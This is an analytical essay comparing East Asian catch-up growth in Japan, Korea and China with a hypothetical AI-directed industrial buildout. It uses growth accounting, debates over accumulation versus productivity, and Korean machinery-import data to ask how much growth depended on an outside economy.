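# Catch-up growth in East Asia as a guide to AI-directed expansion with no outside economy

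## What is being compared and how to judge it

Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts methods and machines already used in richer ones. The best-known large cases are Japan from the 1950s to 1973, South Korea from the 1960s to the 1990s and China from 1978 to the 2010s. Each raised its output by 9 to 10 percent a year for between 18 and 34 years. Forecasters of the economic effects of artificial intelligence are interested in these cases because they show how fast a whole economy, not just one industry, has expanded. The forecasters have in mind an AI-directed sector, meaning a part of production that AI systems plan and run, using robots or human workers. Such a sector might match or beat the East Asian pace if it built factories, power stations and more robots.

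Japan, Korea and China bought machines, materials and know-how from a world economy much larger than their own, and they sold to it. An industrial buildout on the scale of the whole world would have no outside economy to buy from or sell to. The East Asian growth rate may therefore be a poor guide to the world-scale case, and we need to judge how poor a guide it is.

### The growth records

The Penn World Table provides comparable data on national output and capital for 185 countries. Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer (2025), in *Penn World Table version 11.0*, recommend using growth rates from the national accounts to compare growth across countries, so the measure to use is real GDP (a year's output adjusted for price changes) at constant national prices. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes the series. Output grows almost fivefold between 1955 and 1973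 in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*, and twentyfold between 1963 and 1997 in its *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*. For China, the table below uses the official real GDP index from FRED's *National Accounts* series.

| Economy | Fast period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–73 | 9.2% | 7.8 years | 4.0% (1973–90) |
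| Korea | 1963–97 | 9.3% | 7.8 years | 3.7% (1997–2023) |
| China | 1978–2010 | 9.9% | 7.3 years | 7.4% (2010–19) |

The choice of starting years slightly raises the averages for Japan and Korea. Starting Japan in 1950 gives 9.0 percent, and starting Korea in 1960 gives 8.9 percent. Growth was higher in some single years, peaking at 13.1 percent in Japan in 1960, 15.0 percent in Korea in 1973 and 15.2 percent in China in 1984. It later slowed in all three countries, as one would expect if part of it came from catching up.

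China's growth figure is the least certain. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) announced that the database had switched to China's official statistics from a lower series adjusted by the economists Angus Maddison and Harry Wu. In the older release, which FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China* still carries, output grew 7.0 percent a year from 1978 to 2010, doubling about every ten years. Output grew less than 9-fold over those 32 years in the adjusted series, compared with 21-fold in the official index. The Centre's stated reason for the change is alignment with other standard databases, which does not settle which series is more accurate. A third measure, FRED's *Expenditure-side Real GDP at Chained Purchasing Power Parities for China*, comes from the new release, values output at internationally comparable prices,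 and gives 9.3 percent. "Close to 10 percent" is therefore the official figure, and 7 percent is the more suitable one for a reader who distrusts Chinese statistics.

People who argue about AI cite growth in physical quantities as well as GDP. In the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer who builds AI systems wrote that Korea's stock of physical capital grew about 13.2 percent a year at the peak of its boom, and that China's electricity production grew about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. The post presents these figures as historical records without citing a source, but primary data support both.

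Korea's capital stock grew by an average of 13.2 percent a year from 1974 to 1979, and by 17.1 percent in 1978 alone, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*. China's capital stock grew by 12.8 percent a year between 2003 and 2013, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*. Its fastest annual growth since the 1978 reforms was 14.3 percent, in 2009.

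The electricity growth figure comes from two editions of the same official table. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *7-6 Electricity Balance Sheet* gives output in 2004 as 2,203 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours), and the Bureau's later *6-6 Electricity Balance Sheet* gives 3,282 for 2007, an increase of 14.2 percent a year. Another edition of the *7-6 Electricity Balance Sheet* gives 1,640 terawatt-hours for 2002, so China doubled its electricity output in five years. Growth was fastest in 2003, at 16.5 percent.

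Faster rates have occurred, but from very low starting points. ATOMICA, an encyclopedia of nuclear energy on the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's website, lists the generating capacity of Korea's electricity companies in 1961 as 0.37 gigawatts, less than that of one large modern power station. By 1970 it had reached 2.51 gigawatts, growing about 24 percent a year. Over the next decade, from the larger base, the rate fell to about 14 percent.

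### How the precedent entered the AI debate

In *The Great Inflection* (June 2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI able to do most human work would bring "explosive growth". Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, defined this as growth of at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. He put the probability at 65 percent, while Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put it at 10 to 20 percent.

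Early in the debate, Besiroglu cited double-digit catch-up growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea to answer the objection that no such acceleration had ever happened, and concluded that nobody should start from a very low prior probability that growth will speed up. Clancy partly agreed, accepting that growth has accelerated before and that there may be rare cases of sustained growth "within sight of" the levels in question, which is a good reason to allow some chance of a repeat. But economists do not usually attribute the rise of the Asian tigers to a sudden influx of intelligence, so these cases resemble AI-driven growth in speed but not in cause.

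The data support Clancy's caution about the size of the precedent. Besiroglu placed the boom in the 1960s and 1970s, which does not fit China, where the official index grew by less than 6 percent a year from 1970 to 1978, before the reforms. Growth was "double-digit" in good years and good spells, but none of the three long averages in the table reaches 10 percent. An economy growing at China's official rate multiplies its output by 2.6 in a decade, while one growing at 20 percent multiplies it by 6.2.

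The more usual threshold is higher still, at more than 30 percent annual growth of gross world product, the sum of all countries' output. Davidson (2021) set it in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten. Even the best single years in East Asia reached only about half that rate. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, still use the threshold when they discuss the results of GATE, Epoch's simulation model of AI and the economy. With several constraints on growth included and AI automating 40 percent of tasks, the model predicts world growth of 12 percent a year, which Potlogea and Ho describe as on a par with the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

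That comparison is a fair way to show how large the growth rate is, but it would need a further argument to show that the world could grow that fast, because it compares a rate for the whole world with rates that single countries achieved while other countries were richer. Davidson treats catch-up growth separately, noting that many economists divide world growth into growth at the technological frontier, catch-up growth and population growth.

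The economist Benjamin Jones took the distinction further in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's work. Davidson had suggested that AI might raise world income a hundredfold by bringing everyone up to the consumption of today's rich. Jones replied that convergence to income levels that already exist is "a very different type of case" from an advance of the frontier. Most countries fail to adopt the best technology available, often because of weak property rights, corruption or conflict, and anyone arguing from catch-up would have to explain how AI removes those obstacles. Jones's point is about where the methods come from and leaves open where the machines, loans, ore and customers come from, a question neither Clancy nor Besiroglu took up.

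### The missing outside economy

The outside economy is everything beyond the expanding economy or sector that can sell to it, lend to it or buy from it. Its usefulness depends on how large it is relative to what is expanding. Economists call an economy small if its purchases and sales are too small to move world prices. Korea was small in this sense in 1965. Its output was 6 percent of Japan's, according to the Penn World Table, and Japan was only one of its possible suppliers. Korea could double its orders for spinning machines without raising their price, and double its cloth exports without lowering the price of cloth much.

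A country has to pay for imports in money that foreigners accept, called foreign exchange, which it either earns by exporting or borrows. A Korean mill could pay its own workers in won, but the maker of its machines wanted dollars or yen. The terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports, determine how many machines a given amount of exports will buy. Suppose a shirt sells for 10 dollars and a loom costs 10,000, so a thousand shirts buy a loom. If the price of shirts falls to 8 dollars, the loom costs 1,250 shirts, and the country is poorer although its factories work as well as before. Expansion can worsen a country's terms of trade only if its economy is large enough to flood the market for its exports or bid up the price of the materials it imports.

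A closed economy neither trades nor borrows abroad, and the world as a whole is one. This follows from bookkeeping. Every export from one country is an import into another, so when one adds up all countries, exports equal imports and net imports are zero. Every loan is at once somebody's asset and somebody else's debt, so net borrowing is zero too. In symbols, a country's output is

Y = C + I + X − M,

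where C is consumption (public consumption included), I is investment, X is exports and M is imports. Saving is whatever output the country does not consume, S = Y − C, and it follows that

I − S = M − X.

A country that produces 100, consumes 80 and borrows 5 from foreigners can invest 25 while saving only 20. The extra 5 arrives as imports in excess of exports. For the world as a whole, imports minus exports (M − X) is zero, so investment equals saving. Building more machines then requires consuming less or getting more output from existing machines.

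An economy with no outside trading partners loses more than net imports. Even when its trade is balanced, a small country can exchange shirts for as many looms as it wants at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone there knows how to build one. For the world as a whole, getting more looms means moving workers, steel and factory space into making them, and if loom-makers or their tools are scarce, each additional loom costs more than the last.

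In East Asia the outside economy contributed four things:

- machines, and the know-how to use and later to copy them
- finance, which let investment run ahead of domestic saving
- raw materials, at prices the buyer did not itself drive up
- buyers, whose purchases did not depend on incomes at home

These overlap, because export sales earned the foreign exchange that paid for the machines, and a foreign loan often arrived as equipment. Adding four separate estimates would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

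The best first step is to separate the growth that came from adding workers and capital from the growth that came from using them better. This sets an upper bound on what any imported input can explain. The next step is to estimate the four contributions one at a time, in the order listed. The remaining growth should then be checked against the record of economies that traded little and of the world as a whole, which has never sustained anything like 9 percent growth. History alone cannot answer the question, because no past economy could make its own workers in a factory. It is therefore also necessary to calculate how fast an economy can reproduce its machinery if it reinvests everything it makes. The last step is to consider timing, since an AI-directed sector would begin small, with the human economy as its outside economy, and would lose that advantage only as it grew.

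### Two errors to avoid

A worldwide buildout with no outside economy would lose the net inflow of goods and credit, and the chance to buy and sell any quantity at prices somebody else has set. It would still have internal trade. Copper would ship from Chile and chips from Taiwan, regions would specialise, and firms would sell to a market of billions. A country of 20 million people that shuts its borders, by contrast, has to make everything itself, on a small scale and often badly. The poor record of isolated countries will therefore tend to overstate what a world without an outside economy would lose.

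Another easy mistake is to compare a growth rate of GDP with the growth rate of a stock of machines. GDP is a flow, the output of one year. The capital stock is what has piled up over many years, and its growth rate is

g = I/K − d,

where I is the year's investment, K the existing stock and d the fraction that wears out. With a small K, even modest investment makes the stock grow fast, and output need not keep up. Between 2003 and 2013 China's capital stock grew by 12.8 percent a year and its official GDP by 10.3, so that by the end each unit of output had a quarter more capital behind it. In 1980 Korea's capital stock grew by 10 percent while its GDP fell by 1.5 percent. Over the long run the two can stay close, as they did in Korea from 1963 to 1997 (9.8 percent for capital, 9.3 for GDP), but nothing guarantees it over a decade.

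The confusion matters for AI because many forecasts concern stocks or single products, such as robots, chips or generating capacity. The comparable growth rates are Korea's 13 percent for all capital and China's 14 percent for electricity, or, for a product that starts from almost nothing, the 24 percent of Korea's power companies in the 1960s. Inferring GDP growth from such a figure requires an explicit assumption about how the two are linked. For example, the engineer's forum post derives a limit on GDP from a limit on electricity supply, which is valid only if each unit of output continues to need as much electricity as before. Without such an assumption, 30 percent annual growth in the number of robots is not evidence that the world economy will grow at 30 percent.

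## How much of the growth came from added labour and capital

A country can raise its output by putting more people to work, giving them more machines and buildings, or getting more out of the people and machines it already has. It can do the first two on its own, by finding work for idle people and saving more of its income. It can do the third by copying methods from abroad, but only if somebody there already uses them.

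### The accounting formula

Economists separate these sources of growth with growth accounting. If s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, then

growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity.

The weights are income shares because firms in a competitive market pay for each input roughly what a little more of it adds to output. If capital's owners receive 40 percent of income, 1 percent more capital adds about 0.4 percent to output, and 1 percent more labour adds about 0.6 percent. Total factor productivity is the remaining growth, which includes the effects of better methods and management as well as any errors in measuring output, capital and labour.

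A hypothetical economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 250. It invests 35 a year, while 5 percent of its capital, or 12.5, wears out, so its capital stock grows by 22.5, or 9 percent. Labour grows 3 percent, and capital's share of income is 0.4. Capital then contributes 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 percentage points of growth, and labour contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If productivity growth adds another 2.6 points, output grows 8 percent, and about two-thirds of that growth comes from added labour and capital.

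The economy would not keep two-thirds of its growth for long if productivity stopped improving. Investment comes out of output, so when output grows more slowly, investment does too. If the country kept investing 35 percent of its output, growth would fall at once to 5.4 percent, then to about 4.2 percent after ten years, and would eventually approach 3 percent, the growth rate of the labour force. The underlying problem is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers does not keep up.

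### Lewis's model of surplus labour

The economist Arthur Lewis explained in a 1954 article how a poor country can put off diminishing returns for a long time. His model has a traditional sector, mostly family farming, and a capitalist sector that hires workers for profit.

In a hypothetical village, 100 people grow 100 sacks of grain a year and share them equally. Land is so scarce that if 20 people left, the other 80 could still bring in the whole harvest. Those 20 are surplus labour, because each eats a sack a year but adds almost nothing to the harvest.

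A factory owner in town can hire villagers for somewhat more than they get at home, say 1.3 sacks. As long as other villagers would take the job, the owner has no reason to pay more, however productive the factory is. Suppose each worker makes goods worth 3 sacks, so the owner keeps 1.7. If the machinery for one job costs 17 sacks, the profit from ten workers pays for an eleventh job, and factory employment grows 10 percent a year at the same wage. Returns do not diminish, because each new machine has a new worker to run it.

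Profits become a larger share of national income. Lewis assumed that owners save much of their profits while peasants and workers save little, so the national saving rate rises too. He most wanted to explain this rise, because he thought the central puzzle of development was how a country that saves 4 or 5 percent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 percent.

The process ends when the villages have nobody left to spare. Each further departure then reduces the grain harvest, and factories have to bid against farms for workers. If the wage rises to 2.15 sacks, profit per worker halves to 0.85 sacks, and the growth of factory employment halves with it. Wages can also rise earlier if growing towns push up the price of food. Lewis pointed out that owners might then bring in foreign workers or invest in countries that still had surplus workers, but a closed economy has neither option.

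### What Young measured

Economists have long disagreed over how much of East Asia's growth came from adding labour and capital. Park and Lau (2015) describe one camp that credits the cheap absorption of foreign technology and another, the accumulationists, that credits the rapid build-up of capital. The best-known accumulationist evidence comes from Alwyn Young's work on Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In *The tyranny of numbers* (1995), he found that the share of people in work and their level of education had risen rapidly in all four, and the investment rate in all but Hong Kong.

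Young explained the method in the draft version, *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994). He estimated the stocks of five kinds of capital, from housing to machinery, by adding up past investment and subtracting wear. He sorted workers by sex, age and education and weighted each group by its pay, so an hour of an engineer's work counted for more than an hour of a labourer's. For Korea and Taiwan he left out farming, where land matters a great deal and is hard to measure.

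Labour and capital inputs both grew greatly. Between 1966 and 1990, the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent. In Korea, the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27 to 75 percent. Korean investment rose from around 5 percent of output in the early 1950s to nearly 40 percent by 1991.

In Korea's economy outside farming, output grew 10.4 percent a year from 1966 to 1990, capital 13.7 percent and labour 6.4 percent. Workers received 68 percent of income, so capital contributed 0.32 × 13.7 = 4.4 percentage points of annual growth, labour 0.68 × 6.4 = 4.4 points, and productivity the remaining 1.6.

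Many of the added workers came from farming, as in Lewis's model. Korean employment outside farming grew 5.4 percent a year, while total employment grew 2.8 percent. Earlier studies that included farming estimated that Korea's productivity grew about 4 percent a year from the early 1960s to the early 1970s. Young thought these estimates were so high because the studies counted farmland as a large part of the capital stock. Land does not grow, so the studies recorded slow capital growth and attributed too much of the economy's growth to productivity.

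Lewis's account of wages fits Korea less well. Output per worker outside farming grew 5 percent a year, and labour's share of income rose slightly instead of falling. Average pay must therefore have grown at least as fast as output per worker. Part of the rise in pay was a return to education, but Korean industry clearly did not hire at a fixed subsistence wage throughout the 24 years, so its investment boom did not depend on wages staying flat.

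Fernald and Neiman (2011) compare Young's later estimates, for roughly 1970 to 1990, with those in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* by Hsieh (2002), his main critic. The Singapore figure is Young's 1998 revision.

| Economy | Output growth per year | Productivity growth, Young | Productivity growth, Hsieh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.1% | −0.5% | 1.8% |
| Taiwan | 8.8% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
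| Korea | 9.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Hong Kong | 7.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Young estimates that productivity supplied 18 percent of Korea's growth, 24 percent of Taiwan's and none of Singapore's. Productivity growth in these economies was ordinary for the time. For comparison, Young's draft gives annual productivity growth of 2.0 percent for Brazil from 1950 to 1980, and 3.4 percent for Italy and 4.1 percent for Japan from 1952 to 1973. The Japanese figure would be nearly half of Japan's growth in its fast period. Added labour and capital therefore explain growth in the four smaller economies much better than in Japan.

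### Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union

Paul Krugman's 1994 article *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* brought these findings to a wide readership. Krugman argued that Singapore had grown in the same way as the Soviet Union. Economists had found that more workers, more schooling and above all more investment explained practically all of Soviet growth, and they correctly expected it to slow. Many Western observers in the 1950s had instead expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. Singapore had nearly doubled the share of its people in work, which it could not do again. It had also raised investment from 11 percent of output to more than 40, and Krugman called a share of 70 percent "ridiculous".

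Krugman also gave an example with a fixed labour force. Each worker starts with 10,000 dollars of equipment and produces 10,000 dollars a year, and capital earns a 40 percent return. Investing 20 percent of output adds 2,000 dollars of equipment per worker, which raises output by 800 dollars, or 8 percent. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, output is at most 14,000 dollars. If the return has fallen to between 25 and 30 percent, investing 20 percent of output yields growth of only 5 or 6 percent.

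The argument shows that growth from added capital must slow, but not when. Krugman thought 7 percent growth was more realistic for China than 10 percent, yet China's official GDP still grew 10.3 percent a year between 2003 and 2013. He was more cautious about the large countries, granting that Japan had combined fast input growth with fast efficiency growth. China's efficiency had improved dramatically since 1978 but only modestly since 1964, before the Cultural Revolution, so the answer there depended on the starting year. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, disputed Krugman's premise, arguing that East Asian productivity growth was not low if interpreted properly.

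### Hsieh's check from wages and returns

Hsieh measured productivity from prices instead of quantities. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, so if output grows faster than the inputs, wages or the return on capital must be rising. Productivity growth therefore equals wage growth times labour's share of income, plus growth in the return on capital times capital's share.

In the sample economy, capital grows one percentage point faster than output while its share of income stays the same, so the return on each unit of capital falls by about 1 percent a year. Wages grow by 8 − 3 = 5 percent. Weighting these rates by income shares gives 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 5 = 2.6 percent, the same as before, because the two methods must agree when their data are consistent.

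Singapore's national accounts record capital growing much faster than output, which should have sharply reduced the return on capital, but Hsieh found that the return had stayed constant. One explanation was that the accounts overstated investment, in which case Singapore had less capital than Young believed and had used it more productively.

Fernald and Neiman found another explanation. Singapore gave some firms, many of them foreign, cheap loans and tax breaks. Hsieh's data on the cost of capital covered the firms without them and missed the growing subsidies to the others. Pure profits (income beyond the normal cost of capital and labour) were also shrinking relative to capital. Young's method counts these profits as part of the return on capital, so the return he inferred fell faster than the actual cost of capital. After correcting for both problems, Fernald and Neiman concluded that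 Singapore's technology had grown slightly worse over two decades, close to what Young had found. The favoured firms did worst, with negative technology growth despite heavy foreign investment and output growth of almost 10 percent a year.

The evidence now favours Young on Singapore. There was never much dispute about Korea, the only large fast-growing case among the four, because the two methods differ there by only 0.2 points. The gap is larger for Taiwan, but inputs still account for more than half of its growth. The accumulationist result is also strongest for the early years. Park and Lau list their own findings as support for it only for the period before 1986, and in Young's draft Korea's productivity growth rises from 1 percent a year in the 1970s to 2.5 percent in the 1980s.

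### China and productivity catch-up

Recent work on China emphasises productivity. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2023) examines the rise in China's income per person from 6.6 percent of the American level in 1995 to 25 percent in 2019. Its model has one kind of good, households that choose how much to save, and technology that catches up with that of the United States. The catch-up has a ceiling, and each year China closes 8 percent of the remaining gap (measured in logarithms), so the pace of catching up halves about every eight years.

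This simple model tracks China's income per person closely, and with different settings it also fits Japan, Korea and Taiwan fairly well. The best fit for China puts the ceiling on its total factor productivity at 47 percent of the American level. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues project that by 2043 the Chinese economy will be growing at 2.27 percent a year, slightly slower than the American economy at 2.29 percent. A shrinking population accounts for part of the slowdown. The ceiling is the least certain part of the forecast, because it comes from fitting a curve to 25 years of data and the model does not explain why China's productivity should stop catching up at that level.

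By one estimate, productivity accounts for 75 percent of the growth in Chinese output per person. This is much higher than Young's figures for the smaller economies, but much of the difference comes from the method. Income per person grew 8.3 percent a year and total factor productivity grew 3.1 percent. Dividing productivity growth by income growth, as Young would, gives 37 percent. The 75 percent figure also credits productivity with the investment it makes possible, because better production methods raise output, and the same saving rate then buys more machines. Under this method, capital counts as a separate contribution only to the extent that it grows faster than output. In the sample economy, the same change of method raises productivity's share from about a third to 54 percent.

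Young's method is suited to measuring what was added in a given period, while the other method is better for estimating what would have happened if know-how had stopped arriving. An economy with no richer economy to copy is in that second situation, and only new invention could replace the missing productivity growth.

China's record also suggests that investment adds little growth without better methods. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fixed the investment rate at 45 percent of output, its level in 2009, the model predicted much faster growth than China achieved. They suspect that official statistics overstate investment and that much of the money went into projects with low returns. The measured return on capital fell sharply after 2008.

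### How much of this needed an outside economy

In principle, an economy can grow by adding labour and capital without any outside economy. Korea's new factory workers already lived in Korea, and Krugman notes that domestic savings paid for the great bulk of investment in all four of the smaller economies. But Korea bought machines abroad, and growth accounting counts both imported and home-made machines as capital. Some of the 4.4 points that capital contributed in Korea therefore came from the outside economy.

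The China model contains no trade in goods and no foreign loans, and the United States affects China in it only as a source of technology. But the model cannot show that China could have grown as it did with access to foreign technology but closed borders, because its productivity path is fitted to the record of a country that did trade. If imported machines or export orders made Chinese factories more productive, the fitted path already includes that effect. The paper describes trade and foreign investment as among the forces that may work through productivity.

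A closed economy that is already rich also cannot repeat the big increases in employment, schooling and investment that the East Asian economies made from low levels. AI might ease the limit on labour if robots could do people's work and factories could build as many robots as anyone wanted.

### Robots as surplus labour

Such robots would resemble Lewis's villagers in that employers could expand without bidding up wages, since nobody would pay a person much more than the cost of a robot that does the same job. There would always be workers, human or robot, to run new machines. If labour in the sample economy grew at 9 percent along with capital, output would grow 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 = 9 percent without any productivity growth. The capital-output ratio would stay at 2.5, and growth could continue as long as the supply of workers lasted. Unlike villages, which run out of spare workers, a robot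 factory can keep producing them as long as it has materials and energy.

The comparison fails on where the workers come from. In Lewis's model, the villager who moves to industry is already an adult, raised by a family that was feeding him anyway, and the village grows almost as much grain without him. A robot has to be built, using steel, chips and factory time that could have gone into other machines. In the accounts, it is capital that does the work of labour, so investment has to fund the worker as well as the worker's tools.

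The difference can be large. Suppose robots do all the work in the sample economy, cost as much as the machines they run, and wear out at the same 5 percent a year. The capital-output ratio is then 5 instead of 2.5. Investing 35 percent of output adds 7 percent to the capital stock each year, but 5 percent wears out, so growth without productivity gains is 2 percent a year instead of 9.

To get back to 9 percent growth, the economy would have to invest 70 percent of its output, the share that Krugman called ridiculous for Singapore. That share is more plausible where robots do the work, because most of the output no longer has to go to workers' consumption. In the sample economy, wages took 60 percent of output. That income would now go to the owners of the robots, and growth would depend on how much of it they reinvested.

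## What imported machinery and know-how contributed

Growth accounting cannot show how much slower Korea would have grown if it had built all its own machines. The difference depends on how much of its machinery was imported and what the same machinery would have cost to make at home.

### How much of the machinery was foreign

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or shape metal. They make the parts of other machines, including new machine tools. *Industrial Policy and Industrialization in South Korea* (Kim 1984), a report for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), gives Korean machine-tool output and trade from 1971. Subtracting exports from output gives what Korean builders sold at home.

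| Year | Korean purchases of machine tools | Imports | Home-built | Import share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $20m | $18m | $2m | 88% |
| 1975 | $96m | $85m | $11m | 89% |
| 1978 | $311m | $250m | $60m | 81% |
| 1979 | $299m | $201m | $98m | 67% |
| 1981 | $170m | $112m | $58m | 66% |

Korean output of machine tools grew 42 percent a year over the decade, while imports grew 20 percent a year. The import share barely moved until 1978, then fell sharply in a single year as home sales rose by more than half. By 1981 a slump had pushed home sales back below their 1978 level, and the import share stayed down only because imports had fallen even further. Kim reports that the "self-sufficiency" ratio rose from 13 to 51 percent, but it also counts exported machines. Korean builders supplied about a third of the machine tools that Korean factories bought in 1981.

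Bombing and blockade had nearly destroyed Japan's machine-tool industry by 1945, according to Tackney's *Management Policies and Industrial Sector Ecology in Japan's Postwar Machine-tools Industry* (2012). About thirty years later, by the mid-1970s, Japan was exporting more machine tools than it imported, and around 1982 it took the lead in world market share. It has never stopped importing them. In 2023 foreign builders supplied 28 percent of the machine tools Japan used, up from 20 percent in 2018, although Japan exported 79 percent of its own output, according to *Machine Tool Industry Japan 2024* (JMTBA, 2024), the handbook of the Japanese builders' association. Rich economies buy machines from one another because their builders specialise, whereas Korea in 1971 was importing machines it could not make.

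Machine tools are only a small part of investment. Imports supplied 63 percent of the non-electrical machinery that Korea bought in 1982 and 39 percent of the electrical machinery, according to UNIDO's *The Engineering Industry in the Republic of Korea* (1986). Korea imported 3.9 billion dollars' worth of non-electrical machinery and transport equipment that year, or about 6 percent of national output. It was investing roughly 30 percent of output, so these imports made up about a fifth of investment. Adding electrical equipment and metal goods raises the share to nearly a third, but some of those imports were probably parts for televisions and ships that Korea exported, so a quarter is a reasonable estimate of the share of investment that went to imported equipment.

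### How the know-how arrived

A firm can get foreign know-how by buying a licence, which is the right to use another firm's design and usually comes with drawings and advice. It can order a turnkey plant, which a foreign contractor builds and starts up before handing it over. It can also form a joint venture, hire foreign engineers or send its own engineers abroad to train. Buying a machine also lets a firm benefit from know-how it doesn't have, because a weaver can use a modern loom without knowing how to design one.

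UNIDO followed the hydraulic excavator from licensing to production. Samsung's heavy-industry company took a licence from the French firm Poclain in 1974 and started production in 1977–78. It sold few machines until 1982, when sales reached 115. In 1984 it sold 955. Between 40 and 60 percent of each machine still came from abroad, partly because the licence required Samsung to buy some components from Poclain and partly because Korean suppliers could not meet the standard. Samsung charged about 25 percent more than Poclain did in France. Its 10 to 15 design engineers had designed two models of their own, but neither performed well enough for large-scale production.

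Daewoo, working under licence from Hitachi, went further in replacing imports. By 1984 it was making 1,500 excavators a year with 250 Korean subcontractors and 85 to 90 percent local content. But Hitachi's own machines sold in Europe for 60 to 70 percent of what Daewoo charged in Korea. Daewoo still had to buy the hydraulic control valves from Japan, at a high price, and most of its designers spent their time working out how to use the licensed designs. The price gaps may overstate the cost difference, because the Korean government banned imports of some machinery that Korean firms made. Even so, UNIDO regarded Daewoo as a high-cost producer.

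Every large Japanese excavator maker except Hitachi had also started as a licensee, and by 1980 the three largest producers in the world were Japanese. Licensing could therefore lead, slowly, to independence.

Korean firms moved faster with machining centres, which are computer-controlled machine tools that mill, drill and bore. They began production in 1981 and made 118 in 1983, more than Sweden but far fewer than Japan, which was making about 7,000 a year by then. Tong-il, the largest Korean producer, made 110 of the 118 and exported 60, some to Japan. Most of the Korean machines were designed domestically, though UNIDO was not entirely sure that Tong-il's exported model was.

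Korea put off making machinery in the early 1960s because, as Collins and Park explain, its home market was too small and the capital requirements were too large. In 1973 the government began a drive to build heavy and chemical industries, offering machine builders cheap loans, tax breaks and protection from imports. They built too much, and in 1980 Korea's general machinery plants ran at 47 percent of capacity. Replacing imports therefore used up investment that could have gone into industries where Korea was already competitive.

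The contribution of know-how is harder to measure than that of machines. Total factor productivity growth gives a rough upper limit on how much imported know-how added to growth separately from capital. It was 1.6 points a year in Young's figures for Korea and 3.1 points in the study of China by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues. Some of that growth came from domestic improvements, such as better management or the movement of workers to more productive firms. But the figures leave out the extra investment that better methods make possible.

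### Why buying machines abroad raises growth

A poor country can often obtain machines with fewer resources by exporting cloth, rice or shirts and importing the machines than by building them itself. If a loom trades for 1,000 shirts on the world market, and the workers and materials needed to build one at home could have made 2,000 shirts, then importing gives the country twice as many looms for the same workers and materials. Its capital stock therefore grows faster at the same saving rate.

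The sample economy has capital worth 250 and invests 35 a year. Suppose a quarter of that investment, 8.75, is spent on imported machinery that would cost twice as much to make at home. Without imports, the same spending would buy only half as much, worth 4.375 at the old prices. Investment would fall from 35 to 30.6 in real terms, and capital growth from 9 to 7.25 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, output growth would fall by 0.7 points, from 8 to 7.3 percent, not counting any loss of productivity.

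The result depends on the import share and on the cost of making the machines at home. If m is the imported share of investment and c the home cost as a multiple of the world price, the loss of capital growth is

(I/K) × m × (1 − 1/c),

where I/K is investment divided by the capital stock, here 14 percent. Multiplying by 0.4 gives the loss of output growth.

| Cost of making the machines at home | Loss of output growth if a quarter of investment is imported | Loss if half is imported |
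|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the world price | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 times | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 times | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Home firms cannot make them | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

The excavator figures suggest a cost ratio between 1.25 and about 1.7, but the firms that built them had foreign designs and valves. A firm with neither could plausibly face a ratio of 2, and the last row of the table may apply to the most complex machines.

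The loss of growth also fades. If saving, labour growth and productivity growth continue unchanged, about half of the 0.7 points disappears within ten years, because a smaller capital stock needs less investment to keep growing. Output eventually settles about 8.5 percent lower than it would have been, a little more than one year's growth. More expensive machines alone would not have cut growth from 9 percent to 3 percent, but they could have reduced it much more if they had also slowed the arrival of better methods.

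Price data give some support to the idea that machinery is expensive in poor countries. Lee's 1994 working paper, *Capital Goods Imports and Long-Run Growth*, compares machinery and equipment prices in 60 countries in 1980. Prices were 49 percent above the American level in countries with less than a tenth of American income per person, 72 percent above it in the next income group, and 16 percent below it in the richest group. Jones (1994) points out that a tariff on imported capital goods works like a tax on investment, because it raises the price of capital and firms then buy less.

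The price evidence is open to dispute. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow argued in 2007 that machines in poor countries are expensive only relative to consumption goods, which are cheap there. On their reading, a poor country's savings buy few machines mainly because the country is unproductive at making anything it could trade for them. Imports would still help such a country, but removing its trade barriers would help less than the raw price comparison suggests.

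### What the cross-country estimates add

Lee also built a model of growth with imported machinery. A poor country makes new capital by combining home-made and imported capital goods, and its capital stock grows at the rate

A × (1 − θ) × Z^γ.

A is the productivity of capital in making more capital, and 1 − θ is the share of the capital stock used to make capital goods. Z is the ratio of imported to home-made capital goods, and γ measures how important the imported ones are. If γ is 0.25, halving Z makes capital grow 16 percent more slowly, for example at 7.6 instead of 9 percent. Imports provide this gain only while the country has a richer partner. As the country catches up, its own capital goods become cheaper, it imports relatively fewer, and its growth slows to the rich country's pace.

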